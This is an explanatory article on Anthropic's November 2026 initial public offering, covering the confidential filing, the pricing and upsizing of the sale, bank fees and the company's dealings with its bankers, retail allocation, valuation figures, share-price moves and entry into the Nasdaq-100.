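# Anthropic's November 2026 initial public offering

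## Anthropic and how a share sale to the public works

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, first sold shares to the general public in November 2026. It priced them at $83 each on 18 November and closed the deal two days later. The sale raised $81.3 billion, or $93.5 billion after the banks that handled it used their right to buy more shares. About $91.6 billion of the total went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares, Anthropic (2026) reported. It was the largest first sale of shares ever, surpassing SpaceX's, as Dina (2026) noted in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*. People with little interest in share prices followed it too, because Anthropic presents itself as a company that exists to make AI safe, and it was now asking the public to pay for building more powerful AI. In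 the company's video for investors, chief executive Dario Amodei spoke of "an age of miracles" and also said that Anthropic must manage the technology's risks carefully, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

Seven people who had left OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei runs the company with his sister Daniela, its president, and that it has focused on AI safety from the start. Its product Claude, launched in March 2023, is a family of language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, draft documents and write software. Anthropic has sold Claude mainly to businesses and programmers. By February 2026, more than 500 customers were each spending over $1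 million a year. Claude Code, a tool that writes and changes software on a user's instructions, was generating revenue at a rate of $2.5 billion a year, nine months after its general release.

Anthropic is legally a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance the financial interests of shareholders, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its charter. The purpose on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The directors don't have to give safety any fixed weight, so a good deal depends on who sits on the board and who can replace them. Anthropic's arrangements for this are unusual. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the directors, while the founders together hold just over half of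 the general vote.

### Private money before the public sale

Until November 2026 Anthropic raised its money privately, from investment funds, cloud companies and chip makers. Each funding round put a price on the whole company. Companies usually quote that price "post-money", which means it includes the cash investors have just put in. In September 2025 Anthropic announced a post-money value of $183 billion. According to its February 2026 announcement, it raised $30 billion on 12 February at a post-money value of $380 billion. The new investors therefore valued the business at $350 billion without their cash and got about 8% of the company. On 28 May Anthropic raised another $65 billion, at $965 billion.

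According to Anthropic's May 2026 announcement, the sum raised that month included $15 billion that large cloud companies had promised earlier, $5 billion of it from Amazon. The remaining $50 billion was new money.

Anthropic's sales rose even faster than its price, which more than doubled in fifteen weeks. The company reported sales as "run-rate revenue", which scales up the sales of a short recent period to a full year: a shop that takes $1,000 in a month has a run rate of $12,000. Anthropic's run rate was about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and over $5 billion that August. It reached $9 billion at the end of the year, according to the Miami Herald, then $14 billion in February 2026 and more than $47 billion in May. On those figures, the February investors paid about 27 times run-rate revenue and the May investors about 20 times, so the later investors paid less for each dollar of sales.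 They had to believe that the run rate would last, and it did at least into the autumn. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, a pace of $68 billion a year, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

Anthropic was not short of cash when it turned to the public. After reading the main parts of the filing closely, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company had raised about $141 billion over its life and still had $131 billion. But it had also signed contracts to spend $895.4 billion on computing in the years ahead, and there are only so many private investors. *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion* (Fiegerman, 2026) gave the usual two reasons for listing on a stock exchange: the company can reach the widest possible range of investors,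 and its early backers and employees can sell their stakes more easily. OpenAI was preparing its own filing at the time.

### From confidential draft to closing

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. In the United States, the company must register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, and cannot complete it until the SEC declares the registration "effective". The process took Anthropic a little under six months, nearly five of them out of public view.

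| Date in 2026 | Step | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic submits a confidential draft to the SEC | That a draft exists |
| 26 October | Anthropic files its prospectus publicly | Accounts, risks and governance, but no price |
| 2 November | Anthropic files an amendment | Third-quarter results |
| 10 November | The roadshow begins | A price range of $70 to $78 |
| 18 November | Anthropic sets the price; the SEC declares the registration effective | $83 a share, 980 million shares |
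| 19 November | First trade on the Nasdaq exchange, under the symbol ANT | What the market would pay |
| 20 November | Closing | The final total, 1.127 billion shares |

**The confidential draft.** A company may send the SEC a private draft and deal with the staff's comments before rivals and journalists see its accounts. The SEC once allowed this only for "emerging growth companies", a category now limited to companies with yearly revenue below $1.235 billion. It extended the option to all companies in 2017 (Goodwin, *The SEC Staff Enhances Draft Registration Statement Accommodations*, 2025). Without that change, a company of Anthropic's size would have had to go through the whole process in public. Submitting a private draft doesn't commit a company to selling shares. Anthropic (2026) said in June that it now had "the option to go public", depending on market conditions.

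**The public prospectus.** A company must give possible buyers a prospectus, which makes up most of the registration form, Form S-1. It contains the audited accounts, the risks that managers see, the plans for the money and the terms of the sale. If the company has never reported to the public, buyers often can't find this information anywhere else. A company that began with a private draft must publish its filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting to investors, according to BDO's *New Accommodations for Nonpublic Review of Draft Registration Statements*. This gives people time to read it, and Anthropic allowed exactly 15 days. When Anthropic (2026) announced the public filing on 26 October, it had not yet decided the number of shares or the price range, and the cover of the prospectus left both blank.

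**The regulator's review.** SEC staff check the filing for statements that break disclosure or accounting rules, or that are unclear or lack detail. They do not judge whether the shares are a good investment. According to the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*, the order that makes a registration effective does not signal approval or guarantee that the information is complete. A company can lose money every year and still pass if it discloses the losses properly. The staff's comments lead to amended filings, often several (Kiplinger, *What Is an Initial Public Offering (IPO)?*). Companies also amend filings to update their figures. Anthropic's filing of 2 November added a quarter in which revenue grew more slowly and the company returned to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The SEC publishes its letters to the company no sooner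 than 20 business days after the registration takes effect. For Anthropic, that means mid-December 2026 at the earliest, well after investors had to decide whether to buy.

The company then holds a roadshow, in which senior managers present it to large investors, in person or by video, and it names a price range for its shares. Anthropic opened its roadshow on 10 November (Anthropic, 2026).

**The order book.** The underwriters are the banks that market the shares, collect orders, and buy the shares from the company to resell them. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led the group for Anthropic. For example, a bakery chain wants to sell 100 new shares, and its banks ask three funds what they would pay. One wants 60 shares at up to $11 each, another 50 at up to $10, and a third 40 at up to $9. This list of orders is the order book. At $11 the bakery could sell only 60 shares, but at $10 it has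 orders for 110, so $10 is the highest price at which it can sell all 100. If the banks then pay the bakery $9.80 a share and resell at $10, their fee is 20 cents a share, or $20 in total.

**Pricing.** In a real offering, the book is only one of the things that determine the price. The company wants a high price, and so in part do the banks, since their fee is usually a percentage of the sale. But the banks also have to please the funds that buy from them repeatedly, and those funds like a price that leaves room for a rise on the first day. If the bakery's shares jump to $12, the funds have gained $200 on paper, and the bakery may wonder whether it could have charged more. The company makes the final decision. Anthropic (2026) announced its price on the evening of 18 November, the day before trading was due to begin.

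Underwriters place most of the shares in an IPO with investment funds, pension funds, insurers and wealthy clients. Most ordinary investors get their first chance to buy on the exchange the next day, from existing shareholders and at the market price. The company receives none of that money. The price can swing widely at this stage because few shares are for sale, as founders, employees and early investors have usually signed "lock-up" agreements not to sell, typically for 180 days.

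**Closing.** The banks hand over the money and the company delivers the shares. Only at this point does the company have the cash.

### The option, the share classes and the value of the whole

The underwriters' option, which traders call the greenshoe, lets the banks buy up to 15% more shares from the company at the offer price, less their fee, usually within 30 days. The banks normally sell these extra shares at the start, before they have them. The bakery's banks, for example, sell 115 shares to investors although the bakery has issued only 100, so they owe 15. If the market price rises to $12, they use the option to buy the 15 for $147, which goes to the bakery, rather than pay $180 on the exchange. If the price drops to $8, they leave the option unused and buy the 15 on the exchange for $120, which helps to hold the price up.

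Anthropic's banks used their full option on 147 million shares by the second day of trading, which added $12.2 billion to the sale. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Exercises Full IPO Greenshoe, Removing Potential Stock Support* (2026) notes that this also removed the banks' reason to buy those shares on the exchange if the price later fell.

A share class is a group of shares with the same rights. Two classes can have an equal claim on a company's profits but very different voting power. If 400 of the bakery's 1,000 shares carry no vote, someone with 300 voting shares owns 30% of the bakery and casts half of the votes. Someone with 300 non-voting shares also owns 30% but casts no votes. The public bought Anthropic's Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Seven technology companies, including Google and Nvidia, bought $26.0 billion of non-voting Class N shares in a separate private sale at the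 same price of $83 a share.

The figure in most of the headlines is the value of the company. The simple calculation is the share price multiplied by the number of shares that exist. For the bakery, that is $10 times 1,000, or $10,000. If the bakery has also promised its staff 200 shares that it has not issued yet, its fully diluted value includes those too and comes to $12,000.

The same thing happened with Anthropic, and the difference was large enough to confuse people. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported a value of $1.5 trillion at the offer price, which Inquisitr, citing Axios, identified as fully diluted. The shares closed at $97 a day later, but *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) reported a lower value. A reader comparing the two reports could think that the company had lost $200 billion on a day when its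 shares rose 17%. The first figure implies about 18 billion shares, and the second a little over 13 billion. Using the larger count, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day.

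## How Anthropic ran the sale and dealt with its banks

Banks earn a fee in an IPO called the underwriting discount. In return they advise on timing and price, help draft the prospectus, introduce the company's managers to funds, and promise to buy the whole issue. The promise is less risky than it sounds, because the banks sign it on the evening of pricing, when they already have investors' orders. In the United States the discount is typically 7% for a medium-sized IPO. Very large companies negotiate it down to between 1% and 3%, and Facebook paid 1.1% in 2012.

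TMTPost's *Anthropic IPO为华尔街银行带来5.5亿美元承销费* puts the underwriting fee in Anthropic's final filing at close to 0.68% of the sale. On $81.3 billion, that came to about $550 million, or 56 cents on each $83 share. SpaceX, the rocket company that set the previous record in June, paid nearly the same rate, $500 million on $75 billion. At Facebook's rate, Anthropic would have owed almost $900 million.

The banks still earned large fees. According to Chittum (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO nets Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley $113 million apiece*, the last IPO with larger fees was Visa's in 2008, at $550.2 million. Matt Kennedy of the research firm Renaissance Capital told Chittum that Anthropic's fees were 30 to 40 times those of a typical IPO.

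The banks earned nothing on the extra shares they bought under the underwriters' option. In its October prospectus, Anthropic still offered the banks the usual discount on these shares. When the deal closed, it announced that the banks had bought the shares at the offer price and did not mention a discount. Wang and Vinn (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Exclusive-Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers*, that Jay Ritter, a retired University of Florida professor who studies IPOs, said SpaceX and Anthropic had both negotiated a zero fee on these shares. At the rate on the main sale, the banks would have earned another $83 million.

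The banks used the option after one day of trading. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, quotes a former head of capital markets at Bank of America who called this "somewhat opportunistic". Anthropic benefited from the speed because it had the extra money before the shares fell on the second day.

### Who led the deal

Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led a group of 22 banks. Eight others, including JPMorgan and Citigroup, ranked just below them as book-running managers, followed by seven "additional" book-running managers and five co-managers. Chittum gives the commitments and fees of the largest banks. Fees for banks below the top two are estimated in proportion to their commitments, and the last row shows the remainder.

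| Bank | Part of the main sale | Shares it promised to buy | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 20.5% | $16.7 billion | $113 million |
| Morgan Stanley | 20.5% | $16.7 billion | $113 million |
| JPMorgan | 10% | $8.1 billion | about $55 million |
| Citigroup | 10% | $8.1 billion | about $55 million |
| Bank of America | 3% | $2.4 billion | about $16.5 million |
| The other 17 banks | 36% | $29.3 billion | about $198 million |

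Press reports disagreed for months about JPMorgan's role. On 1 June Fortune (2026) named JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley as candidates for key positions. Two days later, PYMNTS's *Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs Land Anthropic IPO* (2026) described the other two as leaders and JPMorgan as "also involved". In July the Miami Herald, citing CNBC, listed all three as lead underwriters. By September JPMorgan was back in the wider group, according to Banking Exchange, which cited the Financial Times. Only the July report listed JPMorgan as a leader, so the bank probably never had that role, though it may have hoped for it.

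The September report also described Morgan Stanley as the favourite for "lead left", the first place on the prospectus cover, which traditionally goes to the bank with the most say over the deal. But the cover Anthropic filed in October lists Goldman Sachs first.

### What Anthropic asked of the bankers

The fees and the list of banks come from Anthropic's filings and announcements. The account of the company's dealings with its bankers is less certain, because nearly all of it comes from people close to the deal who spoke anonymously to Wang and Vinn. Anthropic and the two lead banks declined to comment.

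By these accounts, Anthropic told some of the banks to put only four people, all senior, on the deal. That is awkward because junior staff usually do much of a bank's drafting and checking. One person said that the rule probably came from a fear of leaks and that the banks found a way around it.

Anthropic also asked some senior bank officers to sign documents that would bar the core members of their deal teams from working with its rivals for six months after the listing. The rivals included OpenAI, the programming-tool company Cursor, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. Banks routinely handle conflicts between clients, usually by keeping the teams apart. When the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft went public at around the same time, a bank could choose one of them. Anthropic needed too many banks for that, and some of the people thought this was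 why it tried to bind individual bankers instead. Bankers and lawyers told Reuters that such broad exclusivity is rare. One banker refused to sign because it was hard to find colleagues who could promise to stay away from Anthropic's competitors, several of which were also planning share sales.

Most of the banks had to read documents on NetRoadshow, a platform that records who has opened which page. Each document was watermarked with the banker's name, and nobody could save a copy. The bankers also complained of rushed approvals, late changes and delays in getting Anthropic's financial projections. Companies usually leave forecasts out of the prospectus because missing a published target could bring a lawsuit. The banks' analysts build their own forecasts, partly from what the company tells them, and funds use these to decide how much to pay. If the projections arrive late, everyone has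 less time to test them.

On the night of 9 November, just before the roadshow, a law firm on the deal sent the banks a document about selling the shares in Canada, then told them to disregard it because some of the figures were wrong. It listed about 867 million shares at $70 to $80, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Told Bankers IPO Pricing Figures Were Inaccurate, Reuters Reports* (2026). The next morning, Anthropic announced 825 million shares at $70 to $78, which made the sale about $5 billion smaller at the top of the range. Dina reported that the banks received the correct filing at around 2am New York time and had several hours to approve it. The wrong figures had already reached the press despite the watermarks and the four-person teams, and EconoTimes had published them hours earlier, at 10:30pm.

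Bankers also complained about SpaceX in June, but for a different reason. According to Wang and Vinn's sources, Elon Musk's team told banks how to market the shares and to whom, gave some of them order sizes to fill, and had them sign up without knowing their pay. The same sources attributed Anthropic's conduct to extreme caution. Both companies could treat banks this way because investors badly wanted the shares, which made them easy to sell and gave the banks little bargaining power. Ritter doubted that many other companies could do the same, except perhaps OpenAI.

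### The letter, the video and the website

Anthropic was much more open with the public. It set up a website for the IPO with a founders' letter, a roadshow video, financial highlights and instructions for taking part. SEC rules encourage companies to let everyone watch a recorded roadshow, so a public video is not unusual. The video has 11 chapters. Three feature large customers: the drug maker Bristol Myers Squibb, the consultancy Accenture and the insurer AIG. One covers "frontier and safety research", and others deal with products, computing and the financial model. The financial highlights begin with third-quarter revenue, which was more than 12 times that of a year earlier. They also show that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months.

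The founders' letter has a loftier tone, calling AI "one of the most consequential technologies in human history". It says that, if people manage AI well, it could speed up science and economic growth and bring cures for major diseases within reach. This is quite effective as a sales document because it tells readers how large the gains might be without promising that Anthropic's shareholders will get them.

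In the prospectus, Anthropic also asked buyers to try "not to think of your purchase in purely transactional terms", according to the Financial Times, which Dina cited. The request may attract people who share the company's aims and plan to keep their shares for years. It also warns shareholders that the directors may give up some profit for the sake of safety, so they can't easily claim later that they weren't told.

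### Shares for individuals

Individual investors often get 10% or less of a big IPO. In late October, Anthropic was considering giving them up to 20%, according to *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (Dina, 2026), which cited Bloomberg. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) also reported that up to 20% was set aside. The actual figure seems to have been lower. On the first day of trading, Yicai's *Anthropic IPO中约15%股份售予散户投资者* (2026) put it at about 15%, without naming a source. That would be 147 million shares of the main sale, worth $12.2 billion at the offer price.

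People who wanted shares in the offering had to request them through a participating broker. The underwriters gave each of these brokers a block of shares, which the broker divided among its customers under its own rules. According to Financer's *Anthropic IPO*, brokers can decide who is eligible and can turn customers down. Anthropic warned on its website that buyers were not guaranteed all the shares they requested, or any, and would find out only on the first day of trading.

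Customers of Robinhood, a large American broker for individuals, wanted far more shares than they got. Robinhood's chief brokerage officer, Steven Quirk, said that every customer who wanted shares received at least one, according to CFi.CN's *Anthropic“超级IPO* (2026). A customer with one share had a paper gain of $14 at the end of the first day.

People who tried to invest through cryptocurrency platforms were less successful. Several platforms had planned to sell tokens that track the price of the shares. Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Crypto platform's plan to offer tokenized shares for Anthropic IPO* that one of them, Binance Wallet, could not meet demand and promised its customers refunds and free tokens.

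Large investors often did worse than Robinhood's customers. CFi.CN, citing Bloomberg, says that about 1,200 institutions took part and more than half received no shares, compared with about a third in SpaceX's IPO. Anthropic's shares went mostly to American institutions, according to people familiar with the matter. Christophe Pouchoy, who manages a technology fund at La Financière de l'Echiquier in France, said that the great majority of European investors got nothing. He said demand was so high that the underwriters had to choose among investors.

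### What Anthropic gained and gave up

The lower fees are the easiest benefit to measure. Anthropic paid about $480 million less on the full $93.5 billion than it would have at Facebook's rate.

A loyal group of shareholders would be worth more, but one day of trading is weak evidence that Anthropic has one. Vanda Research, which tracks individual investors, expected them to trade $700 million to $800 million of Anthropic shares on the first day, the most for any IPO in its records, which go back to 2012. It expected their purchases to exceed their sales by only $50 million to $60 million, about half of the figure for SpaceX. That implies sales of roughly $350 million, compared with the $14 billion or so that individuals' IPO shares were worth by the close. Unless Vanda's data leave out a large part of the trading, nearly all of these people kept their shares that day. Some may have done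 so because many brokers penalise customers who sell IPO shares at once.

The main argument against Anthropic's approach is that it may have made the price less accurate. Funds study a company and tell the banks what they would pay partly because they expect shares in return. If the forecasts come late and most funds get no shares, that work is harder and less worthwhile. Orders from individuals don't provide the same information. A PitchBook analyst whom Dina quoted in October called their money "less sensitive to price", which benefits a seller but does little to help the banks find the right price.

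Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they closed at $97 a day later. Ritter estimated that the company gave up about $20 billion as a result. In *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody's bragging about*, Tully (2026) calls this a record. The estimate seems to include the private sale to technology companies, because the public offering alone gives about $16 billion. It also depends heavily on which day's price is used. The shares fell 8.5% on the second day, and using that price reduces the estimate to about $8 billion.

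Even so, the price mattered far more than the fees. One more dollar a share would have brought Anthropic $1.1 billion from the public offering, twice what it paid all 22 banks. It's hard to say whether an ordinary process would have raised the price by that dollar. Investors wanted many times more shares than Anthropic was selling, and popular IPOs often jump on the first day however the company treats its bankers. The annoyed funds could matter more later, because if Anthropic sells more shares to pay for its computing contracts, it will need some of the institutions that got nothing this time.

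## How the price and size were set, and how the shares traded

The expected proceeds of Anthropic's sale grew by a third on the day the company set the price. On 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still listed the terms that managers had presented throughout the roadshow, 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. At $74, the middle of that range, the sale would have raised $61.1 billion. The next evening, Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83, for $81.3 billion. The underwriters' option then took the total to 1,127 million shares and $93.5 billion.

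| | Filing of 17 November | Pricing, 18 November | Closing, 20 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per share | $70 to $78 | $83 | $83 |
| Shares sold by Anthropic | 801.4 million | 956.4 million | 1,103.4 million |
| Shares sold by existing holders | 23.6 million | 23.6 million | 23.6 million |
| Total shares | 825 million | 980 million | 1,127 million |
| Total value | $61.1 billion (at $74) | $81.3 billion | $93.5 billion |

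Anthropic's seven co-founders were the only existing shareholders who sold in the offering, according to the final prospectus. They did not sell more shares when the offering grew, so all the added shares were new and the money from them went to Anthropic. The company received $91.6 billion before fees, and the founders received just under $2 billion.

### Why the price and the number of shares both rose

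The main sale brought in $20.3 billion more than it would have at its original size and the $74 midpoint of the price range. Most of the increase came from selling more shares. The 155 million added shares would have brought in $11.5 billion at $74. The extra $9 a share added $7.4 billion on the original 825 million shares and $1.4 billion on the added ones. The larger sale also increased the underwriters' option from 123.75 million shares to 147 million.

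A company with more orders than shares can raise the price or sell more shares. A higher price is better for the existing owners but may drive away funds the company wants as shareholders. Selling more shares brings in cash and fills more orders, but leaves the existing owners with a smaller part of the company. Anthropic did both but leaned towards selling more shares, which makes sense for a company with computing contracts to pay for. Early in the roadshow, Anthropic cared more about raising enough capital than about a higher valuation, according to a news summary in 第一财经's *龙头科技股涨跌互现，Anthropic收涨4.05%* (2026).

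The price range probably helped as well. On a fully diluted basis, $70 to $78 a share valued the company at about $1.3 trillion to $1.4 trillion, although there had been talk of $2 trillion. A fund that thinks a company is worth $1.5 trillion will place a large order at $1.3 trillion, and the banks can then use the full order book to justify a higher price.

Strong demand drove the price well above expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Verge and, through it, Inquisitr. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price*). Altman had a reason to say so, since OpenAI plans its own share sale in 2027. Order books also tend to exaggerate demand, because funds that expect to receive only a fraction of their order often ask for more shares than they want.

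### The record, compared like with like

*Anthropic IPO Preview* cites the final prospectus for SpaceX's June 2026 sale, which gives $75.0 billion for the main sale and $86.25 billion with the underwriters' option. The second figure is exactly 15% higher, so it is what SpaceX would raise if its banks bought every extra share.

Anthropic's offering was therefore about 8.5% larger than SpaceX's, both before the option ($81.3 billion against $75.0 billion) and after it ($93.5 billion against $86.25 billion). Comparing Anthropic's total after the option with SpaceX's total before it would overstate the lead at 25%. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, called the $107.3 billion total the largest listing on record, but that figure adds the $26 billion private sale to the $81.3 billion main offering.

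Anthropic would not have broken the record under its original plan. Selling 825 million shares at the top of the range would have raised $64.4 billion, or $74.0 billion with the option, both less than SpaceX's main sale. Raising the price to $83 without adding shares would have raised only $68.5 billion in the main sale. SpaceX's valuation at its offer price, $1.765 trillion, was still higher than Anthropic's.

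### $1.3 trillion, $1.5 trillion or $2 trillion

Press reports gave all three figures for Anthropic's value within about a day, because the share price was moving quickly and reporters used both the smaller share count (about 13 billion) and the fully diluted one (about 18 billion).

| Moment | Share price | Value of existing shares | Fully diluted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price, 18 November | $83.00 | $1.1 trillion | **$1.5 trillion** |
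| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $1.5 trillion | **$2.0 trillion** |
| First close, 19 November | $97.17 | **$1.3 trillion** | $1.8 trillion |
| Close on 3 December | $121.04 | $1.6 trillion | $2.2 trillion |

The figures in bold appeared in the headlines. Constantin's "more than $2T" multiplies the first trade's price by the larger share count. The $1.3 trillion in Cirrone and Chu (2026), *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills*, fits the first closing price and the smaller count. At 12:17pm on the first day, Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* showed a market value of $1.27 trillion but a count of 7.58 billion shares, which would have been worth only $728 billion at the price then.

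Comparisons with other listed companies usually use the smaller share count. By that measure, Anthropic was worth $1.58 trillion on 3 December, just below Meta's $1.63 trillion, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). The larger count is better for comparisons with Anthropic's private funding rounds, because private valuations usually include promised shares.

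It is harder to say what the investors in May paid for the equivalent of one current share, because Anthropic almost certainly split its shares before the IPO, replacing each old share with several new ones. In a ten-for-one split, for example, one share worth $100 becomes ten worth $10 each. A split would explain why Forge Global, which runs a market in the shares of private companies, lists a price of $259.14 a share for one of Anthropic's private rounds, three times what the public paid. At that price, 18 billion shares would be worth $4.7 trillion, but the highest private valuation was $965 billion.

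Dividing Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion by 18 billion shares gives about $53 a share. However, Anthropic created about 1.4 billion of those shares in November, and excluding them raises the figure to about $58. The public therefore paid roughly 50% more per share than investors had in May, less than six months earlier.

### The first day

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, 34% above the offer price. Early bets on the grey market had pointed to a price of about $105, a gain of 27%. Nasdaq sets the opening price of a new share by matching the buy and sell orders that have built up, and on the first morning there are usually many more orders to buy.

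The shares rose to $115.10, but within about half an hour they had fallen to close to $97, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). By 12:17pm, Google Finance showed that investors had traded 312 million shares. That equals almost a third of the main offering, though the same share can be traded several times. The shares closed at $97.17. The Nasdaq Composite also rose more than 1% after Anthropic's opening, then finished 2.3% down, but the wider market's decline can explain only a small part of a 13% fall in half an hour.

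Someone who invested $10,000 at the opening price of $111.50 had about $8,715 at the close, a loss of $14.33 a share. The same investment made at the day's high would have lost nearly 16%. Investors who had received shares at the offering price of $83 were up 17%. They did better than those who bought at the open entirely because they had access to the offering. Buyers at the open could not have known that the first price would be close to the day's high.

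SpaceX's shares had a calmer first day in June. They opened 11% above the offer price of $135 and closed 19% above it, so even people who bought at the open had gained about 7% by the close. Constantin reported that Anthropic had "a bigger first-day pop", which was true only of the opening price.

### Money left on the table

Ritter estimated what Anthropic gave up by multiplying the first day's gain by the number of shares sold, a common measure. The gain was $14.17 a share, which comes to $20.4 billion including the shares from the private sale, $16.0 billion for the public offering alone, and $13.9 billion if the option is also excluded.

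The claim that Anthropic set a record for money left on the table seems to hold only if the private sale counts. SpaceX's 19% gain on $86.25 billion is about $16.4 billion, slightly more than Anthropic's figure for the public offering.

The measure shows roughly how much the new shareholders gained at the expense of the old ones. If Anthropic could have sold at $97.17, it would have needed only 963 million shares to raise the same $93.5 billion. It sold 164 million more, so the existing owners gave up about an extra 1.3% of the company, a small loss compared with the value of what they kept.

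This calculation doesn't prove that Anthropic could have charged $97.17. The closing price is the price of the last shares traded, while the banks had to sell about a billion shares in one evening. At $97, some funds would have bought fewer shares and others none. Later prices change the result even more than the second day's did. By the close on 25 November the shares had fallen slightly below $83, and the same calculation would have shown that Anthropic had charged a little too much. By 3 December it would have shown $42.9 billion left on the table. Neither price is good evidence of what the funds would have paid on the evening of 18 November.

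### Below the offer price and back

The shares fell again on the second day, along with most technology shares. They touched $85.12 in the morning, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Slide 12% as AI Stock Rout Spreads Across Global Markets* (2026), and closed at $88.91. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reports that they dropped as low as $73.85 the following week. That was a third below the opening price, 11% below the offer price, and almost exactly in the middle of Anthropic's initial price range.

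The banks used their option so early that they no longer had a reason to buy shares on the exchange below $83. New shareholders lost a possible source of support shortly before they needed it, while Anthropic kept the extra money.

The shares recovered as quickly as they had fallen. On 25 November they closed higher while shares in AI hardware suppliers fell (Deutscher, 2026, *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*). After the Thanksgiving holiday, Anthropic's shares gained 10.98% in one day (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*) and almost 16% the next trading day. By 3 December they had risen for six sessions in a row.

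| Date | Closing price | Compared with $83 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | $97.17 | +17% |
| 20 November | $88.91 | +7% |
| 25 November | about $82.80 | slightly below |
| 27 November | about $91.90 | +11% |
| 30 November | $106.45 | +28% |
| 1 December | about $110.80 | +33% |
| 3 December | $121.04 | +46% |
| 4 December | about $126 | +52% |

The prices marked "about" are calculated from the reported daily changes. The last one is the least certain because its source, 新浪财经's *AI股集体下跌，为啥Anthropic还能逆势涨？* (2026), is a note that the publisher labels as AI-generated. The note gives a gain of 4.1% and a record close for 4 December. The shares reached $124.17 soon after the opening that day and had fallen to $114.44 by 9:47am, according to the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026).

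A better mood in the market explains some of the rise, but not most of it. On 27 November, for example, the Nasdaq Composite rose by 2.3%, about a fifth of Anthropic's gain that day. The small supply of shares may have made the swings larger in both directions, since the public offering covered only about 9% of Anthropic's existing shares. For the same reason, the rise from $82 to $121 in six trading days is weak evidence that investors had carefully judged the whole company to be worth about 50% more.

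### Entry into the Nasdaq-100

Late on 3 December, Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq-100 before trading opens on 21 December. The index tracks 100 of the largest non-financial companies on the exchange. Funds that copy the index hold the same shares in the same proportions, so they will have to buy Anthropic whatever its price. More than 200 investment products with over $800 billion in assets track the index, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026).

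According to MarketWatch, some index providers relaxed their rules before SpaceX's IPO, and a new company can now join the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days instead of waiting months. Anthropic reaches 15 days on 10 December. Nasdaq timed Anthropic's entry to coincide with the annual reshuffle of the index, and will announce the other changes on 11 December.

Estimates of how much the funds will buy vary widely:

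- Bloomberg Intelligence expects about $4.6 billion, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Joins the Nasdaq-100*.
- Inquisitr cites market estimates of roughly $6 billion, of which the largest fund, Invesco QQQ, would account for $4.5 billion.
- JPMorgan expects more than $12 billion, according to the technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

The analysts may be making different assumptions about how many of Anthropic's shares the index will count. Even the highest estimate is well below the $21.6 billion of Anthropic shares that investors traded on 4 December alone, according to 新浪财经. But much of that trading was people buying and selling again within hours, whereas index funds keep what they buy. At the price on 3 December, $12 billion would buy almost 9% of the shares sold in the public offering.

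The announcement can't have caused most of the recovery, because it came after the close on 3 December, when the shares had already reached $121.04. Traders knew the rules, though, and some probably bought early, hoping to sell to the funds later. If many did, the price could fall after 21 December despite the funds' purchases.

Parekh objects to the fast route because it makes ordinary savers buy a company before it has any record on the market, and he compares them to force-fed geese. However, an index of the largest companies on Nasdaq would be misleading if it left out one worth $1.6 trillion, and a longer wait doesn't guarantee a lower price. Anthropic's first weeks of trading still support Parekh's point about the short record. A fund that had to buy at the close on 3 December would have paid nearly 50% more per share than one that had to buy on 24 November, and neither could have chosen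 the date.

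## The $26 billion private sale to suppliers and partners

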